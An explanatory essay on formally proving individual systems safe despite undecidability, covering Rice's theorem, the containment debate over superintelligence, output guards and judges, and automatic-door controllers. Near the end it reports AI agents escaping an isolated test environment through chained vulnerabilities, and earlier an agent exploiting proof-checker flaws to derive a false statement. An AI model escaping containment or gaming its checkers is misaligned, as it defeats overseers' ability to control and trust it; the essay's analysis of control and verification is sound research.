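# Can a Specific AI System Be Proven Safe When No General Proof Exists?

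## What it means to prove that a system is safe

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking every step, that a model of a system meets its specification, which is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. Alan Turing proved a small program correct in the late 1940s, and the goal has changed little since. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, described the goal as replacing tests of particular cases with a proof that a machine can check. A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, for example that two trains never share a stretch of track or that a program never writes outside its own memory.

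Rice's theorem (1953) and closely related results show that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is safe. This does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe, though many people think it does. In *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Crocker (2019) wrote that he had heard several times that the halting problem (the question of whether a program ever stops) rules out proofs that software is correct.

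### Two claims and their quantifiers

The theorem and the conclusion that people draw from it are different statements:

- There is no algorithm V such that, for every system S, V answers correctly whether S meets the specification P. In symbols: ¬∃V ∀S (V is right about S).
- For this particular system S₀, there is no proof that S₀ meets P. In symbols: ¬∃π (π proves that S₀ meets P).

The theorem rules out a universal verifier, meaning a single algorithm that works for every system, but a system-specific proof, which concerns S₀ alone, may still exist. The theorem implies only that every verifier V fails on some system S. That system can differ from one verifier to the next, and the usual argument constructs it from V. The argument therefore does not show that there is a single system on which every verifier fails.

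For any single system, a correct algorithm trivially exists, because either the program that always prints "safe" or the program that always prints "unsafe" is right about it. A program can therefore be right about a system without examining it, so the system's users need a reason to believe the answer, such as a proof.

Similarly, no procedure settles every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge drew this analogy in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), its reply to a paper on the impossibility of containing advanced AI. CSER also pointed out that if the lack of a general proof ruled out proofs about specific programs, even a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops would be unpredictable. A forum thread, *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, contains another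 counterexample. Some programming languages have rules so strict that every program their compilers accept is certain to halt, although the compilers also reject some programs that would have halted.

The Busy Beaver problem is a large-scale example. It asks which Turing machines, idealised computers with a finite table of rules and an endless tape, eventually stop when started on a blank tape. No algorithm can answer this for all machines. But *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) answered it for all 181,385,789 five-state machines that had to be considered, and the proof assistant Coq checked the result. Much of the proof relied on partial checkers. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes these programs, each of which specialises in one kind of endless behaviour and outputs "unknown" when it cannot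 decide. The checkers could not decide thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, note that undecidability also affects individual systems, because for any fixed mathematical theory, some safe programs have no proof of safety in it. If every safe program had one, anybody could check a program by listing all possible proofs one after another and, between proofs, running the program on more inputs for more steps. This procedure would eventually find either a proof of safety or a violation, making it a universal verifier, which undecidability rules out. But the argument does not identify the programs that lack a proof, and engineers choose which programs to build. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose starting from components with proven properties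 and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties, instead of trying to certify an arbitrary AI model afterwards.

### The conditional form of a proof

Every proof that a specific system is safe is conditional. It shows that the system meets a specification if certain assumptions hold. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that formal verification provides a 100% guarantee, "given specified assumptions". Proposals for AI are also conditional. *A Framework for Ensuring Robust and Reliable AI Systems* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for a certificate that an AI meets its safety specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings.

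A finite proof can cover infinitely many runs, usually by using an invariant. This is a property of the system's states that holds at the start, is preserved by every step, and rules out the bad event. Suppose a program starts at 0 and adds 2 forever, and its specification is that it never displays an odd number. The invariant is "the number is even". It holds at 0, adding 2 preserves it, and an even number is not odd. These three checks cover infinitely many states without anyone having to run the program.

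McCarthy's example of an airport landing controller shows how such a result can be true and still not prevent an accident. The program receives requests to land, detects whether an aircraft has cleared the runway, and can tell pilots to land, slow down or follow another plane. Suppose the specification is that it never clears an aircraft to land until the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program's outputs obey that rule is a purely mathematical question, but a safe landing also depends on accurate sensors, working radios, pilots who follow instructions and the absence of planes that do not use the system. If a pilot ignores an instruction, assumption A is false, and the planes may collide even though the theorem remains true.

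The specification can also miss what its writers meant. A controller that never clears any aircraft to land satisfies the rule, but the aircraft run out of fuel. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith objected to the word "verification" because a program can be proven correct and still not do what its makers intend.

Finally, the proof covers a model of the machine, not the machine as built. McCarthy lists some of the ways the two can differ: the hardware can fail, the manual can misdescribe the hardware, or the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) can translate wrongly. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives an example involving software agents that spend money. A proof can establish that the recorded payment stays within budget, while the service being paid charges additional fees that the record omits. Careful authors write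 "the machine behaves like the model" into A, but only inspecting and measuring the built machine can support that assumption.

Kang and Kim add that the proof checker must itself be sound, meaning that it never certifies a system that lacks the property. They report that the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed three soundness flaws in one 2026 release, and that an OpenAI agent had used one of them to produce two derivations of a false statement. McCarthy's answer still seems right: the checker is a single program, so people can examine it far more carefully than they could examine each of the systems it checks.

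### Fetzer's objection

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued from the gap between model and machine that program verification is impossible. In *Program verification* he distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures and so suited to deductive proof, from programs, which cause things to happen in a physical computer. He reasoned that people learn how physical things behave by observation, which never yields certainty. Engineers can therefore test a running machine but never prove how it will behave, and a completely reliable method of guaranteeing its performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

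The article drew many letters. A later reply, *Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019), posted to the same mailing list as Crocker's message, argues that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and that if the specification is a logical truth, every program meets it by a one-step proof. This refutes the impossibility claim as worded but little else, since nobody wants a specification that every program meets.

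The logician Barwise (1989) gave the better answer in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, where he argued that Fetzer's standard would rule out all of applied mathematics. A theorem about orbits applies to actual planets only as far as the model fits them, and astronomers have evidence for the fit, not a proof of it. Computers are if anything an easy case, because people build them and understand them well. Barwise also quoted C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, as saying that deduction from a program's text reveals all the consequences of executing it. The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to say that the quotation lacked Hoare's original condition, "in any given environment".

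Fetzer was right that every theorem about a physical machine is conditional, and he himself allowed for "relative" verifications. But his conclusion that verification gains little does not follow. A proof moves the doubt from every untested run to the assumptions, the specification and the fit of the model, so testers can concentrate there. Some evidence suggests that this works. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) cites a study of compilers in which the bugs found in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, were in its unverified parts.

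### What each kind of evidence licenses

Exhaustive checks and deductive proofs rank highest because both show that every run of the model meets the specification. An exhaustive check visits every reachable state, and Kang and Kim count it as a proof because the list of cases is complete. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. For 30 bits, that limit is about a billion, which an ordinary computer can check, but for 300 bits it exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. A deductive proof, such as one that uses an invariant, avoids the enumeration, but a person or program must find the argument.

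A statistical bound supports a weaker conclusion, that failures are rarer than some figure, with some stated confidence, provided that the sampled cases resemble those the system will meet. It is the right goal when the absolute claim is false. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, the researcher Anthony Corso observes that one can always find some freak situation in which a self-driving car in a city will crash. Such a car cannot be proven never to crash, but it can still have a low crash rate. The condition about sampling is a serious one for software. Symons and Horner (2019) argue in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* that the errors in a program need not follow any distribution to which ordinary statistics applies.

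Tests without a sampling argument rank below the bound. Passing one supports a conclusion about a single case, though failing one refutes the universal claim. Symons and Horner point out that even a short program of 1,000 lines, with a two-way branch every ten lines, has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) paths through it. A driver trying out a car can infer how it will behave in similar conditions, but a program that passes one test may still fail in a neighbouring case. Paulson compares this to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

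A track record shows how a system behaved in the cases that happened to arise. Unlike bench tests, those cases come from real conditions, but they include few rare events, and the record gives no assurance once conditions change. It is debatable whether a track record ranks below deliberate tests or alongside them. A structured argument, which safety engineers call a safety case, depends entirely on the evidence it assembles, and its conclusion is only as strong as its weakest necessary step. However, making a safety case requires somebody to defend the assumptions of a proof.

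A system can be safe without anyone being entitled to trust that it is. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state Turing machine that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, one of the oldest open problems in mathematics, holds that no such number exists. If halting is the bad event and the conjecture is true, the machine is safe, but nobody can certify it without a proof of the conjecture.

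### Four senses of complexity, and intelligence

People often say that a proof is difficult because the system is too complex. "Complex" has at least four meanings here, and a system can be complex in one sense but not in another.

A short program can be very hard to verify. The Goldbach machine fits in a table of 25 rows, but proving whether it halts is as hard as settling Goldbach's conjecture. For one of the thirteen difficult five-state machines, the Coq proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

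Other methods can still prove a system safe when it has too many states to check one by one. The program that counts in twos has infinitely many states, yet a one-line invariant is enough for the proof.

Computer scientists measure how hard a property is to check by how the work grows with the size of the problem in the worst case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects results showing that even simple properties of a common type of neural network are NP-complete to verify, which means that every known method takes exponential time on the worst instances. For one idealised type of transformer, the architecture behind language models, the problem is harder still. The paper uses these results to argue against general guarantees of alignment. But they are worst-case results, and the paper grants that a restricted system or property may remain easy to check.

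A verified program may have to work among people, weather and other machines, and its proof needs assumptions about all of them. Barwise thought that modelling a computer, or even the solar system, was easy compared with modelling a user, whose beliefs, wishes and dexterity may all matter. According to a University of York (2022) white paper, systems that people call fully autonomous already operate on railways and in factories, where the surroundings are relatively controlled.

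Developers can sometimes prove that a system obeys a rule even when it is too intelligent for them to predict. The makers of a strong chess engine cannot foresee its moves; if they could, they would play as well as it does. Yet they can prove that it plays only legal moves. A small separate routine checks each move the engine proposes against a list of the legal moves in the current position. If the move is on the list, the routine plays it. If it is not, or if the engine has proposed nothing when its time runs out, the routine plays the first move on the list. If the list is empty, the game is over. The proof depends only on the routine and the rules of chess, so it still holds if a stronger engine is substituted.

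A component of this kind is a guard, meaning a simple, checked part that blocks or replaces the unsafe outputs of an unchecked one. Melo and colleagues propose the same construction for AI models in general, with a "judge" function that inspects each output and substitutes a harmless one if necessary. They require that the model always finish its computation, since the judge needs an output to inspect. In the chess routine, the clock ensures that the computation finishes. The guarantee covers only what the judge's criterion tests. A short program can decide whether a chess move is legal without any skill at the game, because legality depends on the position, a little of the game's history and a few pages of rules. Nobody has written down a comparable test for "harmless", and Melo and colleagues regard defining it, rather than filtering the outputs, as the main practical difficulty.

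## The theorem that no checker can judge every program

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, is the best-known attempt to draw a conclusion about AI from undecidability. In it, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that limits inherent to computing make it impossible to contain a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. They had made the argument in a 2016 preprint of the same title, but the journal version drew much more press coverage. According to CSER, many popular summaries presented it as a refutation of the idea that anyone can design complex AI systems without unintended consequences. The paper's theorem is correct and its proof is short, but there is disagreement about the premises used to apply it to superintelligence.

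### The two-line program

Alfonseca and colleagues model an AI as a program R that receives the state of the world as its input D and acts on the world according to its output. They suppose there is a checker, Harm(R, D), which always finishes and returns "true" if running R on D will harm humans and "false" if it will not. A second program, Control, blocks the run if Harm returns "true" and otherwise allows it.

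To show that no such checker exists, they take any program T and any input I for it, and write:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm humans
```

The first line harms nobody, because T runs in isolation from the outside world, but it may never finish. The second line calls a routine that is harmful by definition and takes a finite time, and the computer reaches it only if T halts. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if and only if T halts on I.

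Suppose that Harm exists. To find out whether T halts on I, we can give Harm the program HaltHarm, with T and I as HaltHarm's input, without running HaltHarm. Harm returns "true" if T halts and "false" if it runs forever. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program and every input.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a compact version of the proof. Suppose all programs are numbered, and a program called Halt correctly decides whether program n halts on input n. We can then write a program G that takes n as input, runs Halt on it, and loops forever if Halt outputs "halts" but stops if Halt outputs "runs forever". G is itself a program, so it has a number, g. On input g, G halts exactly when Halt outputs that it runs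 forever. Halt is therefore wrong about G, so no correct Halt exists, and neither does Harm.

A checker that may run forever can detect any harmful program by running it, because the harm will occur after finitely many steps. It can't confirm that a program is safe this way, since harm may still come after a thousand harmless steps. Pérez-Acle proves that, for prohibitions, some procedure eventually confirms every violation, but none eventually confirms every safe program. For some other rules, no procedure can confirm every violation either. Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it has received. If one version of the report is longer, the program has leaked something, but an observer cannot always tell whether the shorter report has ended or is just slow. The rule that every request must eventually get an answer has the same difficulty, since no finite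 record shows that an answer will never come.

Using AI to search for violations does not remove the limit. Kang and Kim consider a checker in which a trained model proposes inputs that might break a program, and a second component tests each one. Every violation the checker reports is real, but if it must stop after some computable number of proposals, it misses infinitely many unsafe programs. A better model finds more violations with the same number of proposals, but a search that finds none still doesn't prove the program safe.

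### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem extends the argument from halting to almost any property of the function a program computes. Let φₑ be the function that program e computes, which is undefined on inputs on which e never halts. Let P be a set of such functions. If some program computes a function in P and another computes a function outside P, then no algorithm can decide, for every program e, whether φₑ is in P.

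The proof reuses the two-line program with a different second line. The version in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) starts with a program q whose function is in P. A new program takes an input y, runs T on I, and then returns q(y). If T halts, the new program computes the same function as q. If T runs forever, the new program computes the empty function, which is undefined everywhere. If the empty function is outside P, the new program's function is in P exactly when T halts, so an algorithm that decided membership in P could determine whether T halts. If the empty function is in P, the same argument works with a q whose function is outside P.

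The theorem applies only to properties of the function that a program computes. Alfonseca and colleagues state it for any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, which is too broad. Having fewer than 100 states is a non-trivial property, since some machines have it and others don't, but anyone can check it by counting. Anyone can also check whether a machine halts within five steps by running it that long. This matters in practice because a safety rule can refer to a program's text instead of the function it computes. A checker can enforce the rule "contains no instruction that opens a network connection" on every program, but it will also reject programs that contain the instruction and would never run it.

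Strictly speaking, "harms humans" is not a property of a computed function either, since a program can act on the world without returning anything. HaltHarm covers this case directly. Pérez-Acle also proves a version for every rule that depends only on a program's observable behavior, provided the rule permits some programs and forbids others.

Two results from 2026 relate the limit to size. Pérez-Acle shows that if a machine can check the evidence for every entry in a sound rulebook n bits long, the rulebook omits some compliant program of about n bits. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, measures a case by the length of its shortest description and proves that every fixed sound verifier has a threshold above which it fails to verify some compliant cases. Some complex programs can still be verified. For example, a program that prints a greeting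 and carries a million random digits it never uses has no short description, but it is obviously safe. Hasan recommends that each system come with its own proof.

### From every program to a superintelligence

The argument against containment needs more than the theorem. Laid out as premises, it runs as follows:

1. No algorithm decides, for every program and every input, whether the run will harm humans.
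2. A superintelligence can run any program on any input, and the state of the world may present it with any of them.
3. It can perform at least one action that harms humans.
4. To contain it is to block its harmful runs and allow all the others.

Therefore, no algorithm can contain a superintelligence.

The first premise is the theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues assume the second and third explicitly, and the fourth is their definition of containment. They defend the second by arguing that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs a fully general programming language, powerful sensors and the whole state of the world as its input. They say formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains.

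The argument needs a stronger second premise, namely that the AI can run arbitrary programs as subroutines and do harm depending on how they turn out. The ability to run any program is not enough to make harm undecidable. The first line of HaltHarm runs an arbitrary program, and the proof depends on counting that line as harmless because the program is isolated. A machine that did nothing else could run every program and still be provably harmless. Harm becomes undecidable only because the harmful action waits for the arbitrary program to finish.

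The fourth premise requires a control program that never errs in either direction. A control program that blocks everything contains any AI perfectly but makes it useless. Less extreme control programs block every harmful run and only some harmless ones, which makes them sound but not complete. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that in the best case people will have to accept a small but positive error rate. Under the theorem, all of those errors could be unnecessary refusals. Pérez-Acle accordingly gives the gatekeeper the easier task of finding a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The gatekeeper may admit or refuse any of the remaining programs.

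Alfonseca and colleagues also compare containment to the Busy Beaver problem. When they wrote, the answer was known only for machines with fewer than five states, and they reasoned that a superintelligence must be harder to judge because it is vastly larger. Blanchard and colleagues have since settled the five-state case, confirming that the record that stood in 2021, 47,176,870 steps, is the maximum. But the comparison would be weak even without this result, because the Busy Beaver question for n states covers all n-state machines, including the most difficult, while an AI developer has to judge only one system. Even a machine with a million states is easy to judge if it simply steps through them in order and stops.

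### The reply from Cambridge

CSER's reply, published in February 2021, accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion. Its main objection is that engineers work with particular programs, which they can write to be easier to verify.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection, so they assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs. CSER answers that developers could build an AI that does not. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a system that ran programs indiscriminately would hardly deserve to be called superintelligent. A superintelligence would presumably choose programs that are likely to finish and to help with its task. Alfonseca and colleagues had also quoted Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that such a person could carry out any program, but people have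 reasons for what they do, so it would be odd to call them unpredictable in principle.

The point about particular programs seems decisive against the claim that safety proofs are impossible. The point about subroutines is weaker than it was in 2021, because developers now build AI agents that write and run programs. Nobody can list those programs in advance, so Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper has to judge each one as it arrives, and a gatekeeper that never approves unsafe code will sometimes refuse safe code. The claim that a routine is "likely" to finish is also only statistical.

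CSER adds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs support this, since the obstruction came from programs built to defeat the checker and was not typical of random ones. But some very small machines have so far proved too hard to predict, though nobody designed them to be difficult. A Russian news report, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026), describes a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge used to study eleven six-state machines. The system found rules that summarise many steps of each machine at once, and the proof assistant Lean confirmed them. Even with an exact description of how these machines behave, nobody knows whether they halt. A proof may still be found, so they are not known to be unpredictable in principle.

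CSER concedes that a program can be predictable in principle but not in practice. Programs can be very complex and have unintended consequences, which CSER calls "a great potential source of risk". CSER's reply therefore removes one argument that nobody can prove an advanced AI safe, but it does not show that anyone can. That depends on the system and on what its developers want to prove about it.

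### A program that set theory cannot certify

Studying one program at a time does not always help, since Kang and Kim's argument shows that any fixed theory leaves some safe programs without a proof. That argument names no such program, but it is possible to write one down for ZFC, which stands for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice. Nearly all of ordinary mathematics follows from the axioms of ZFC. Consider this program, Z:

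```
for each possible proof from the axioms of ZFC, in turn:
    if it is a valid proof that 0 = 1, harm humans
```

Checking one proof is mechanical, so Z is easy to write. If ZFC is consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from it, Z searches forever and harms nobody. If ZFC is inconsistent, Z eventually finds a proof that 0 = 1. Z is therefore safe exactly when ZFC is consistent.

The equivalence is elementary enough that ZFC can prove it. A ZFC proof that Z is safe would therefore yield a ZFC proof that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. So if ZFC is consistent, Z is safe, but ZFC cannot prove that Z is safe. A ZFC proof that Z is safe would show that ZFC is inconsistent, and hence that Z is dangerous.

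Programs like Z do not have to be long. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published the first explicit Turing machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle, and others have since made such machines much smaller. The table shows some of the steps, taken from BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*.

| Date | States | Builder |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear |
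| July 2023 | 745 | Johannes Riebel |
| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* explains that the first machine's builders thought a search through proofs would take a great many states, so they instead used a statement about graphs that the logician Harvey Friedman had connected with the consistency of another theory. Their result had two weaknesses. Aaronson acknowledges in *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on* that it assumed the consistency of a system stronger than ZFC, and BusyBeaverWiki notes that Friedman's result has no published proof. The 215-state machine does search through proofs, and it comes with a formal verification in Rocq (formerly Coq).

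These machines halt where Z would do harm, but adding a harmful second line to any of them, as in HaltHarm, makes it a program like Z. The smallest number of states at which ZFC fails in this way is unknown. It is at least 6, since Blanchard and colleagues settled whether each five-state machine halts, and at most 215. Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20.

When a program's safety is only an open question, a later proof could settle it. Aaronson, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, also announced a 5,372-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is false. For ten years nobody could say whether that machine would run forever. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, announced a 17-million-line proof of the hypothesis. According to Understanding AI's *An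 Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians ran several Lean proof checkers on it and found every step valid. If the proof is right, the machine never halts, and a program that does harm only if it finds a counterexample is safe. No such proof can settle whether Z is safe as long as ZFC is the only theory allowed.

A stronger theory can prove that Z is safe, but it fails on another program. If one adds the axiom "ZFC is consistent", a proof that Z is safe takes a few lines. But the enlarged theory, if consistent, cannot prove the safety of a program that searches for contradictions in that theory. BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine that plays this role for ZFC plus an axiom that certain enormous infinite sets exist. People also cannot pick a new theory for each program they want to certify, because they could then add "this program is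 safe" as an axiom. Kang and Kim therefore require the theory to be fixed before anyone chooses the statement to prove.

In practice, Z is not very worrying. "Z is safe if ZFC is consistent" is an easily proved theorem, and most mathematicians accept its assumption, which makes it more secure than the assumption that a sensor works. Z is still an exception to CSER's point about particular programs. A developer who wants a proof has to avoid building a system whose safety depends on a question like whether ZFC is consistent.

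### Building systems that can be checked

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build AI systems only from proven components. This still leaves them plenty of choice, since a finite set of components can be combined into infinitely many systems.

The first property they build up in this way is halting. A neural network consists of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear functions, each of which takes a finite time. One layer therefore always finishes, and so does any finite stack of layers. A language model runs its network repeatedly, producing one piece of text each time, until it produces a marker that ends the text. Nothing guarantees that the marker will come, so the surrounding software stops the model after a fixed number of pieces.

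An AI agent lacks this guarantee, because its program calls the language model in a further loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving the system a goal of the form U = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds every possible reward. The counter seems the better basis for a proof because it stops the system whatever its goal, while the growing cost works only if the system pursues U.

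If a system always halts and every input is L bits long, its safety is decidable. A program can run the system on each of the 2ᴸ possible inputs and pass each input and its output to a judge function, which returns "true" if the output is acceptable and "false" otherwise. If the judge returns "true" for every input, the system is safe by the judge's standard.

Checking every possible input is usually infeasible. Melo and colleagues give 2⁸⁰ inputs as an example of a tractable limit, and ten characters of text, at eight bits each, reach it. A message of 1,000 characters has 8,000 bits, which gives about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible inputs. They also mention a shortcut for neural networks, which divide their inputs into regions and behave linearly within each. A checker could go through the regions instead of the inputs, but verifying a network remains intractable in the worst case. Limits on running time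 have a similar drawback. Pérez-Acle shows that a rule about a program's first T steps is always decidable, but that any checker that is never wrong must take almost T steps on some program.

The bound on the length of inputs is essential. Melo and colleagues write that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable as well, but this is not true if inputs can be arbitrarily long. For example, a variant of Z could receive a number n, check only the nth possible proof, and give a harmful output if that proof shows that 0 = 1. This variant halts on every input, but it is safe on all inputs exactly when ZFC is consistent, so ZFC still cannot prove it safe.

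Melo and colleagues' third measure is a filter that replaces any output the judge rejects with an acceptable default. It is a guard, like the routine that checks a chess engine's moves. With this filter in place, the variant of Z can be proven safe without settling whether ZFC is consistent, because the filter would block its harmful output.

The proof assumes a correct judge, which nobody yet has for a standard as broad as "harmless". Melo and colleagues compare the judge to existing filters for language models, such as Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block harmful outputs. But developers train those filters on examples, so nobody has proved that they recognise every harmful output.

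The filter also needs an acceptable default for every input. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a ventilator may have no setting that is harmless in every situation. A judge that looks at one output at a time also misses harm that builds up over several. For example, an agent might send three messages that are harmless individually but together reveal a password. To prevent this, the judge would have to examine the whole history of the agent's actions, and somebody would have to specify which histories are acceptable.

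Finally, the system must be able to affect the world only through the filter. This is an assumption about the machine as built, and it can fail even after careful testing. Kang and Kim recount how, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from an isolated environment that the company had tested and validated. The agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities and left through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access.

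## An automatic door

One of the first examples in Michael Sipser's textbook *Introduction to the Theory of Computation* is the controller of an automatic door at a shop. People enter from the front, and the door swings open towards the rear. A pad in front of the door detects someone approaching. According to the lecture slides *Finite Automata*, a second pad behind the door lets the controller keep the door open until the person has passed all the way through and stop it from hitting someone standing behind it.

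The controller has a single bit of memory, which records whether the door is open or closed. The pads give four readings, depending on whether someone is on neither pad, the front pad only, the rear pad only or both. Two states and four readings make eight cases, so a table with eight cells describes everything the controller can do. The table in *CSci 301 Lecture Notes* gives the new state for each case:

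| Current state | Neither | Front | Rear | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Open | Closed | Open | Open | Open |

If a customer walks in and the pads read front, both, rear and neither in turn, the door opens at the first reading, stays open for the next two and closes at the last. A closed door stays closed when people are on both pads. Florida International University's *HomeWork3 Z3*, a course exercise about a similar door, explains that the door would hit the person behind it if it opened.

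### A proof in two cells

Take as the specification "the door never starts to move while someone is on the rear pad". The door starts to move only in the cells where the new state differs from the current one, and there are two of these:

- The door is closed and the reading is "front", so it opens.
- The door is open and the reading is "neither", so it closes.

Nobody is on the rear pad in either case, so the controller meets the specification. The proof covers every sequence of readings, however long, because each step uses one of the eight cells.

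The specification suits only this type of door. The same lecture notes give a controller table for a sliding door, which opens when someone steps on the rear pad. That controller violates the specification, but it is harmless because the door slides sideways and hits nobody.

### Adding the swing

The table treats the door as if it opened and closed instantly. Suppose someone steps onto the rear pad one second after the door starts to open. The controller's state is already "open", and the cell for "open" and "rear" contains "open", so the door keeps swinging and hits the person. The theorem is still true, because the rear pad was empty when the door started to move.

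The obvious repair is to add the states "opening" and "closing", as in an exercise from Denison University's *CS281*. Four states and four readings make 16 cells. The designer must now decide what the door should do when someone steps on the rear pad in mid-swing. In the Denison exercise, pressing a button makes a closing door reverse. Reversing is risky for a swinging door, because the pad does not show which side of the moving door the person is on, so either direction could be the wrong one. It is safer to stop the motor, which requires a fifth state, "stopped", and brings the table to 20 cells:

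| Current state | Neither | Front | Rear | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | Opening | Closed | Closed |
| Opening | Opening* | Opening* | Stopped | Stopped |
| Open | Closing | Open | Open | Open |
| Closing | Closing* | Opening | Stopped | Stopped |
| Stopped | Closing | Opening | Stopped | Stopped |

The asterisks mark cells in which the door keeps moving until it reaches the end of its swing and then becomes open or closed. To detect when the door has stopped there, the controller needs a switch at each end, like the two in the garage-door controller of the University of British Columbia's *Assignment 4* (1997). Two switches have four combinations, so there are now 16 possible readings and 5 × 16 = 80 cells.

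We can now strengthen the specification to require that the controller turn the motor off, or leave it off, whenever someone is on the rear pad. To prove that it does, we check that "opening" and "closing" never appear in the last two columns. Those columns have ten entries, which stand for 40 of the 80 cells because the switches make no difference there.

This proof also has limits. If the edge of the door moves at half a metre per second and the controller reads the pads ten times a second, the edge can travel five centimetres before the controller reacts, and the door then coasts after the motor stops. Engineers have to measure the door's weight and speed to judge whether that is acceptable. The proof also assumes that the pads work and cover the whole area the door sweeps.

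### The door that never moves

A door controller that never moves the door meets both specifications, like the airport controller that never clears an aircraft to land, so the specification must also require the door to be useful. One such requirement is that the door eventually stands open if someone stays on the front pad and nobody steps on the rear pad. The repaired controller meets this requirement because, in the "front" column, the states "closed", "closing" and "stopped" all lead to "opening", which leads to "open", where the door stays. This proof needs the further assumption that the motor can complete the swing.

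This controller does not meet the stronger requirement that everyone who arrives at the front eventually gets in, because one person who stays on the rear pad can keep the door shut. *Finite State Machines* (Kawash, 2010) describes a door that can open in either direction, with three states and twelve cells. It stays closed when people are on both pads, so two people who meet there must wait until one of them steps back. The designer has to decide how much convenience to give up for safety.

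Safety sometimes requires a door to open. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) lists four requirements for a train door. The door must stay locked while the train moves, the train must not move while the door is unlocked, the door must not harm anyone in the doorway, and passengers must be able to open it by hand in an emergency once the train has stopped. A door that never opened would fail the last requirement.

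### Each new variable doubles the states

A real door controller might also track whether the shop is closed for the night, whether the fire alarm is on and whether the backup battery is low. Each added yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states. Twenty such variables give about a million states, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one.

Exhaustive checks are still useful for small industrial systems. In *The CLEARSY Safety Platform*, Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020) took an electrical relay circuit that controls a railway signal, translated it into a program, and checked the program exhaustively in a few seconds. The check showed that the circuit lacked one of the properties they tested, as the railway company that supplied it had expected, and helped them find a mistake in their translation. They had not yet tried the method on large circuits.

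Even the 300-variable door can have a short proof. Suppose its designer wires the rear pad to cut the motor's power whenever someone stands on it, whatever the rest of the controller does. The proof that the motor never runs while someone is on the rear pad then takes one line and doesn't require examining the other variables. The wiring is a guard, like the routine that checks a chess engine's moves. It doesn't ensure that the door is useful, though, because a fault elsewhere in the controller could still keep the door shut all day.

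### Platform doors on the Paris metro

Metro platform doors separate passengers from the track, and if they open when no train is there, somebody may fall. Around 2006 RATP, the Paris transport operator, tried out such doors on three platforms of line 13. The French company ClearSy built the controller, called COPPILOT. RATP could not modify the trains, so the controller had no connection with them and had to use platform sensors to detect when a train had arrived, stopped and opened its doors.

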